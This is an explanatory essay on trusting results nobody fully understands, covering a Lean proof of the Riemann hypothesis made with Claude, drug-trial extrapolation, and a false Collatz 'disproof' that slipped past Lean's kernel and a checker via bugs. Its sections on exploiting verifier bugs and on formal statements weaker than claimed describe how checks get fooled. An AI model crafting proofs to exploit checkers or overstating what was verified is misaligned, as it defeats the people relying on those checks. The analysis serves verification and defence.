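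London's argument applies to a tool used for the task it was tested on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule in a simpler model trained on the same data.

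### Carrying a result over to people nobody has tested

The pneumonia program would have failed because the hospital was about to change how it treated patients. Any trial faces a version of this problem, since it measures an effect in the people who took part and doctors then treat others. The average benefit in a new population depends on who is in it:

average benefit = *w* × *b*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *b*₂

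Here *w* is the share of people with some relevant trait, *b*₁ is the average benefit for them and *b*₂ is the average benefit for everyone else. Researchers can use the formula only if they know which trait matters, and they cannot learn that from the average in a trial.

Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, does little until a liver enzyme called CYP2C19 converts it to its active form. According to the US label, about 2 per cent of white patients and 14 per cent of Chinese patients convert it poorly. The large trial that led to its approval enrolled mostly white patients. Suppose the drug prevents ten heart attacks per 100 people who convert it well and none among those who convert it poorly. It would then prevent an average of 9.8 heart attacks per 100 white patients and 8.6 per 100 Chinese patients, so the trial's average would be fairly accurate for Chinese patients too. But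 about one Chinese patient in seven would get no protection, and doctors can identify those patients only because someone worked out what the enzyme does.

CAST's result does not apply to everyone either. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts, partly because those hearts lack the scarred muscle in which slowed signals seem to be dangerous. Someone who knew only the trial's death rates would have no principled way to decide who else should avoid the drug.

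Relying on mechanisms here raises a problem that Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the "extrapolator's circle". To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new group, researchers seem to need to study it in that group, but if they could do that, they would hardly need the original result. Steel answers that they need to compare only the steps where the groups are likely to differ. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, in *Problems with Using Mechanisms to Solve the Problem of Extrapolation* (2013), reply that researchers often do not know which steps those are. Fialuridine supports their objection, because nobody in 1993 knew that a transporter in human mitochondria was a step worth comparing between mice and people.

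Gene editing is a more favourable case, because engineers built the treatment from parts and know which part they are changing. Two children with different mutations in the same gene could receive the same editor in the same fatty particles, with a different guide RNA for each child. Doctors would learn a good deal from the first child about how the liver tolerates the particles, but little about where the second child's guide might cause unwanted edits. Under the FDA's February draft, a manufacturer could therefore add a version for a mutation that no trial had included, if laboratory tests showed that it edited its target and a new search for edits elsewhere supported its safety.

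The FDA developed this idea during 2026. In June it issued a draft on reusing existing knowledge between editing products, and on 27 October it published *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), which covers licensing a family of such products and managing it afterwards. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026) reports that Beam Therapeutics, which makes base editors, expects each new version to need about 10 per cent of a full development package. As of mid-November, no version had passed review by this route.

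KJ's doctors are also moving to prime editing, a more flexible tool that can rewrite short stretches of DNA as well as single letters. CHOP's *New FDA Plausible Mechanism Framework Spurs Development* describes their work on it for several diseases like his. A child treated this way would benefit from what doctors learned about KJ's disease and his liver, but the editor would be different, so the search for unwanted edits would have to start again.

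## The Riemann hypothesis: a machine-checked proof that no one yet understands

A search for unwanted edits can always miss something, but a proof can settle a theorem completely because the theorem covers only what its statement mentions. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 he published the proof as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper explaining the argument.

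According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge admitted three days after the release that the figure Torres gives for written versions of the proof, more than 250,000 pages, was a joke. He also admitted that the code was full of junk, but pointed out that it compiled.

### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, in a paper on how many prime numbers there are below a given size. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann's own remark that it was "very probable" and that he had given up looking for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts". It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

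ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has the form *x* + *iy*, where *i*² = −1, and *x* is its real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros because they are easy to find. It also has infinitely many non-trivial zeros, starting at about ½ + 14.13*i*. The Riemann hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero has a real part of exactly ½.

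The zeros determine how far the number of primes can be from its predicted value. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at any *x* above about 2,700 is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ (8π), which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

Testing could never have proved the hypothesis. By 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion non-trivial zeros, but infinitely many remained. Such evidence can also mislead. The logarithmic integral, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number, is too high in every case that anyone has computed, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The smallest numbers for which this is known to happen are near 10³¹⁶, far too large for anyone to check by counting primes.

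### How a proof assistant works

People who use a proof assistant write mathematics in a formal language, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. This short theorem in Lean states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The statement is everything before `:=`. It introduces four natural numbers, assumes that *a* is twice *m* and *b* is twice *n*, and concludes that *a* + *b* is twice (*m* + *n*). `ha` and `hb` are names for the two assumptions.

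The last line is the proof. The command `rw` rewrites the conclusion using the equations in square brackets. The two assumptions turn it into 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). `Nat.mul_add` then multiplies out the right-hand side to give 2*m* + 2*n*. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is complete. If the conclusion had been *a* + *b* = 2 × *m* × *n*, the sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error.

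`rw` produces a much more detailed proof in which every step follows one of Lean's basic rules. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks those steps. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. A fault in `rw`, or in the reasoning of the person or AI writing the proof, might therefore prevent a valid proof from being finished, but it could not get a false one past a sound kernel.

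The rule for brackets comes with Lean, already proved from the definitions of addition and multiplication. For more advanced work, people use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. All of this rests on Lean's rules and on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes the classes of two equivalent objects equal when objects are sorted into classes.

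### Earlier proofs that were too long to read

Mathematicians had relied on very long computer proofs for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The task is to colour every whole number from 1 up to some limit red or blue, so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this can be done up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove that the lower limit works. To rule out 7,825, they had to eliminate all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. They used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce these to just under a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in about two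 days. The full proof filled 200 terabytes. A program can check the proof, but the proof doesn't show why colouring first fails at 7,825.

The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any explanation, whereas other long computer proofs cover arguments that people already understood. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof of a theorem that Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, and presents the machine check as the new part.

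### Reading the formal statement

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions that people should ask about an AI-written Lean proof (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

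Someone has to read the formal statement to know whether it matches the informal one. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. His version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well formed.

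Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's code proves it. The definition is a single line of Lean with five parts:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, |
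| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the definition by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause that excludes negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample, since the zeta function is zero there and the real part of −2 is not ½.

The clause about 1 makes no difference. The zeta function has no value at 1, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. If it had given 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement would have been false without the clause. The first version that the mathematician David Loeffler announced lacked the clause until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

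The definition also depends on the meaning of `riemannZeta`. If someone had defined it to always equal 5, it would have no zeros and the "hypothesis" would be trivially true. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ruled out a doctored copy of the library. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

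Having a valid proof makes the statement easier to judge. The proof shows that the statement is true, so a reader only needs to check that it isn't weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The two exceptions could have weakened it, but mathematicians make the same exceptions.

Other famous problems are much harder to state in Lean. Buzzard mentions that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. A mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

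### The wider theorem

Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of them is

*L*(*s*) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

One Dirichlet *L*-function helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave a remainder of 3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of a Dirichlet *L*-function with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has a real part of ½.

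These statements needed separate reading because their wording was new to the release, whereas other people had already reviewed Mathlib's definition of the original hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland points out that the word "strictly" is essential. For example, the sum over odd numbers 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … is a Dirichlet *L*-function equal to (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(*s*). The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at 0, at about 9.06*i* and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. These would all be counterexamples if the statement included zeros with a real part of exactly 0.

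That mistake would have made a proof impossible. A more dangerous mistake would be to impose conditions that no number can meet, such as a real part both above 1 and below 0. Lean would then accept a short proof that establishes nothing about the zeros. The statements to read, including Mathlib's, come to about twenty lines, so an expert can look for this kind of mistake without reading the other 17 million.

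### Checking that the code proves the statement

To compile Lean code, a computer processes every file and reports any step that fails. This can take a powerful machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's modules (Lean files) without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of people have since reported the same result.

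Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its author claims. It might change the meaning of a name in the statement, or add an axiom that assumes the result. To rule out a change of meaning, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs, `comparator` and a mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in this file. To check for added axioms, Sutherland listed those behind each of the five theorems in the release and found only Lean's three standard ones. The list would also have revealed any step skipped with the word `sorry`, because Lean treats that as an extra axiom.

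This leaves the possibility that the kernel has a bug and accepted an invalid proof. Other programmers have written their own checkers, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Sutherland's page gives these results for 20 November:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted the full proof | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
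| con-leche, an independent checker | Accepted the full proof | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, an independent checker | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |

Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Two more checks were still running that evening. One of them ran Lean's kernel on a single exported file of the whole proof, and the communities' statement the next day reported that the kernel had accepted it too. The communities had reason to be careful, because people had found bugs in the kernel earlier in 2026. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, which gives some protection against faults in Lean's logic as well as in its code.

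Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same AI that had helped write the proof. This would be a serious weakness if others had to rely on his report, but he published the exported proof, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checkers on it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, also run with Claude Code, and links to other checks.

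On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version, also made with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. Rubinstein's team ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

### Confidence without comprehension

The people who checked the proof are almost certain that it is correct. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Sutherland as putting the chance that anything is "fishy" at "approximately zero". The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" and said they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas.

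Few experts would have believed Alpöge without the code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the outline in his announcement made no sense to specialists, one of whom wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics himself, and wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

Torres describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, released the same day and written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it online and, about eight hours later, added that several people, using AI models, had reported problems in it. Readers could follow Masullo's argument but could not be sure it was right, the reverse of their position with Alpöge's proof.

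Mathematicians soon worked out part of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and explains how they fit together. The proof puts an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, this sum would eventually exceed the limit, so no such zero exists. The non-trivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so none has a real part below ½ either.

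The hard part is proving the upper limit, and the outline does not make that easy to follow. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in more traditional language, with help from several AI models. The guide's 22 November draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

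An earlier AI proof that no non-trivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line was easier to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through it by October.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want a proof they can understand and share. Such a proof contains ideas that others can use, and it lets readers see why a theorem is true without trusting anyone else. They are right that a certificate does neither. But traditional proofs also require trust in practice, since few mathematicians check every result they use, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their objection is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but not to doubt the theorem.

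### What people can do with a theorem they do not understand

A programmer can rely on a theorem without knowing anything about its proof. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a simple test for prime numbers is fast and always correct if the generalized hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later worked out how many calculations are enough. To test a number *n*, a computer repeats a short calculation with each whole number from 2 to 2 × (ln *n*)², and if *n* is not prime, at least one of the calculations will reveal that. For a 100-digit number, this takes at most about 106,000 calculations, whereas trial division might require dividing by every prime up to 10⁵⁰. In 2002, other mathematicians found a slower test that needs no unproved hypothesis. Alpöge's proof now guarantees that Miller's faster test works too.

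A machine-checked proof guarantees only the statement that was checked. The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, the most possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that for infinitely many primes *p*, the decimal for 1/*p* repeats only after *p* − 1 digits, but he assumed the Riemann hypothesis for a wider class of functions than Dirichlet's. Alpöge's theorem does not cover all of those functions, so it does not complete Hooley's proof. Someone who understood Alpöge's argument could try to extend it to the rest, but knowing that checkers accepted it does not show how.

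Within those limits, the certificate is enough because the whole claim is formal. The zeros of the zeta function depend only on its definition, so they will not change after 20 years or when new people use the theorem. A drug, by contrast, can be exactly the molecule its makers intended and still harm a patient in a way nobody thought to look for. The proof files could still do harm as software, so Buzzard runs AI-written Lean code in an isolated environment in case it deletes something. The Lean and Mathlib communities avoided this danger by checking an exported proof that contained no code to run. The remaining risks are that the twenty lines do not mean what mathematicians think they mean, that Lean's axioms contradict one another, or that every checker has the same flaw.

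## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: how machine checking can fail

In July 2026, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two separate checkers accepted a false proof. It claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 6 gives

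6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It would be false if some number led to a different loop or to values that grow without bound. People have tested it extensively for nearly a century without finding such a number.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan found the trick and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

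Once a checker accepts one contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by any number *n* gives 0 = *n*, so all numbers are equal and every equation between them is true. Someone could therefore have used the same bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture just as easily.

### Two bugs at once

Lean's kernel and the old copy of nanoda had different bugs. The kernel did not check one part of a certain kind of definition. The old nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name that appeared there. The false proof contained an expression that the kernel did not check and the old nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

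Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because AI models had become good enough to find them.

Lean's developers had recommended independent kernels in slides from June (Lean, 2026), because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular faulty proof. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. If one checker copies the other's method, that chance may be close to 1 in 100. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

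The calculation applies to accidental errors. An attacker who wants to get a false proof past both checkers can keep searching, and needs to find only one that works. A second checker makes the search harder, because the same proof must exploit a bug in each.

So far this danger seems to come from people. Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, from the Lean Language Reference, advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious.

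Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that made a nonsensical proof appear checked on the screen.

### A checker with its own proof

A more thorough repair is to prove that a checker cannot accept a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had pointed out that a checker written in Lean is a good candidate for this, because Lean is designed for both writing programs and proving things about them. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would include it.

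The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and each proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. A contradiction such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set. The proof then shows that whenever con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, that statement's set has a member. The empty set has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof that 0 = 1.

This proof covers con-leche's method, but a computer runs a compiled version of it. A bug in the compiler or the supporting software might make the compiled program behave differently from the one in the proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly matching bugs, so a proof that passes both checkers is very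 unlikely to have passed because of a compiler error.

| Checker | What its user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's rules, the kernel's code and its compiler |
| nanoda | Lean's rules, nanoda's code and the Rust compiler |
| con-leche | Set theory, the official kernel that checked con-leche's proof, and Lean's compiler and supporting software |
| con-ron | Set theory, the official kernel, Aeneas, and Rust's compiler and supporting software |

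The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so that proof could be wrong if the kernel has another bug. But the bug would have to affect this particular proof, which other checkers can also examine.

The assumption about set theory is harder to remove. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when a certain version of set theory is. This version adds to the usual axioms the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Nobody has found a contradiction in it, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Any proof that this version is consistent would therefore have to assume something beyond its axioms.

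A user who keeps asking what supports each guarantee will therefore reach things they must take on trust. The repairs leave few such things, and replace thousands of lines of unverified code with assumptions that many other people have reason to test.

### Paulson's criticism of the design

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts Lean with systems that assume only a few basic principles and construct everything else from them. Those systems build complicated definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles many of these definitions directly, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the code.

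Paulson also objects to storing a full record of every proof so that other programs can check it. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have done without these records by letting only the kernel's rules create a theorem. The records take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compares keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down. For users whose main concern is soundness, he recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

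The first criticism is strong, and Lean's developers have partly acted on it. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and in August Breitner released a tool that constructs Lean's complicated definitions from a small set of basic ones.

The second is weaker. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more bugs in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Stored proofs also help a user who does not trust the supplier. Volunteers could run several checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they had its complete record.

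### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would accept some "disproofs" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the conjecture is false if stated for all of them, because 0 is even and half of 0 is 0, so the procedure never reaches 1 from 0. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that this version is false, but we would learn nothing about the real conjecture, which covers only positive integers.

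Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem has the same fault, since *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. No sound checker will accept a proof of it. Any checker should accept the refutation, though, and someone who read only the theorem's name might then think Lean had overturned Wiles's proof.

These mistakes are easy to notice because the results are absurd. A statement that is true but too weak is easier to miss. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the fact that √(*ab*) is never more than (*a* + *b*)/2 when *a* and *b* are at least 0. An AI might write "at least 1" instead. The new statement is true and Lean will accept its proof, but it does not cover pairs such as ¼ and ½.

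OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives some idea of how often formal code proves less than the accompanying paper claims. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated three of them. None of the three came with Lean code. Buzzard notes in his Xena post that 290 theorems did, but that for about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but readers may see "checked in Lean" and assume that it refers to the main theorem.

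Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar gap in a project that uses AI to look for faster ways to multiply large numbers. Five of the project's ten parts were labeled "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases.

Even a correct formal statement does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's result that solutions to certain equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. If the Lean statement is correct, the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof cannot assume that Lean checked it.

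### Why long definitions make this worse

The more lines of definitions a statement depends on, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. If each line independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the twenty or so lines behind the Riemann result would have a 0.2 per cent chance of containing at least one, and 5,600 lines would have a 43 per cent chance.

A recent statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about that many lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and he regards the proof's existence as by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

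This evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left a real group off, the statement would be false and a sound checker would reject any proof. But if a loose definition let in groups that do not belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the checker would still accept a valid proof of it.

Software can confirm that two formal statements are the same, but it cannot determine whether either one means what people intend. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if the question is also formalized, and a person must eventually judge whether that formal version is faithful.

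AI models can help with this judgement, but they make mistakes too. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which one model was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time when it judged that a result had been formalized, because the Lean statement was weaker than the original. Another model never made this mistake but recognized only 52.4 per cent of the results that had been formalized. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. For instance, trying 0 as a starting number would immediately expose the error in the misstated Collatz conjecture.

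### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Some critics think machine checking is a mistake in principle. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal verification would never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read, criticize, simplify and use it, and that long mechanical proofs never go through this process because nobody reads them.

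In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's release. They make three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

Their objection about specification is that definitions need long human scrutiny. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler found that the corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to produce flawless proofs of misread questions in the same way. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), on DeMillo's blog, gives a possible example. A website invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open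 problems, and many of the proofs its software has accepted addressed the wrong question.

Buzzard largely agrees about the danger, since he first checks whether any Lean proof has the right statement. But he says a Lean expert can usually tell easily. Euler's case also partly supports formal methods. A checker would have rejected a proof that covered the picture frame, so Euler would have had to say which solids he meant. But he could not have used the checker to find out which choice would be most useful to later mathematicians.

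The regress objection is that every checker is software that something else has to check. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can hide malicious code in programs whose source code looks innocent. They also warn that one false theorem in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless. These risks are real, as the Collatz incident illustrates, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate the case. They say that users must trust the AI's reasoning, when the purpose of a checker is to let users avoid this. They also blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure, whereas de Moura describes two unrelated bugs. The developers' answer to contaminated libraries is to recheck them whenever a better checker appears, and Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

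Thomas Hales had defended Lean's reliability a month earlier in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He wrote that mathematicians can translate work in set theory into Lean's kind of logic and back. Someone who already trusts set theory, with its larger infinite sets, therefore has little extra reason to distrust Lean's rules.

Hales also knows the limits of human checking. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that after years of work the journal's referees were only "99% certain" and could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and others then spent about 20 work-years on a machine-checked version. Readers who rely on referees are also trusting a check that can fail, and they cannot rerun it as they could a machine check.

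DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because it conveys only one bit of information, whether it has been verified. They challenge AI companies to send someone to a mathematics meeting who can explain a result and answer questions about it. This is a fair test of whether anyone understands a proof, but not a good test of whether the theorem is true. Some users, such as a programmer who relies on Miller's test for primes, only need to know whether the proof has been verified. Hales says he cares about the reliability of mathematics in supporting science and civilization.

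Some mathematicians accept a proof checker's verdict but are uneasy about doing so. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Formal checking can also improve an author's understanding. Fukui, a psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal returned his paper without a full review, and the reviewer advised him to formalize the argument in Lean, which he spent months doing with AI coding tools. At the last step, he had to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had never proved that claim.

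## Interactive proofs: questioning a prover stronger than oneself

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions instead of reading a fixed file as a Lean checker does, and each answer has to fit the earlier ones. This lets a weak verifier check claims that would take it far too long to work out alone, including some that have no known short certificate.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, so her chance of answering correctly in all *k* rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds.

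The test depends on the coin, because if she had learned the pattern of his swaps in advance, she could pass with identical balls. Passing also shows only that she can tell the balls apart, which she could do by a scratch he had never noticed as well as by colour.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol applies the same idea to a long calculation. The example here uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so that 26 = 9. Let

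g(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + *y*

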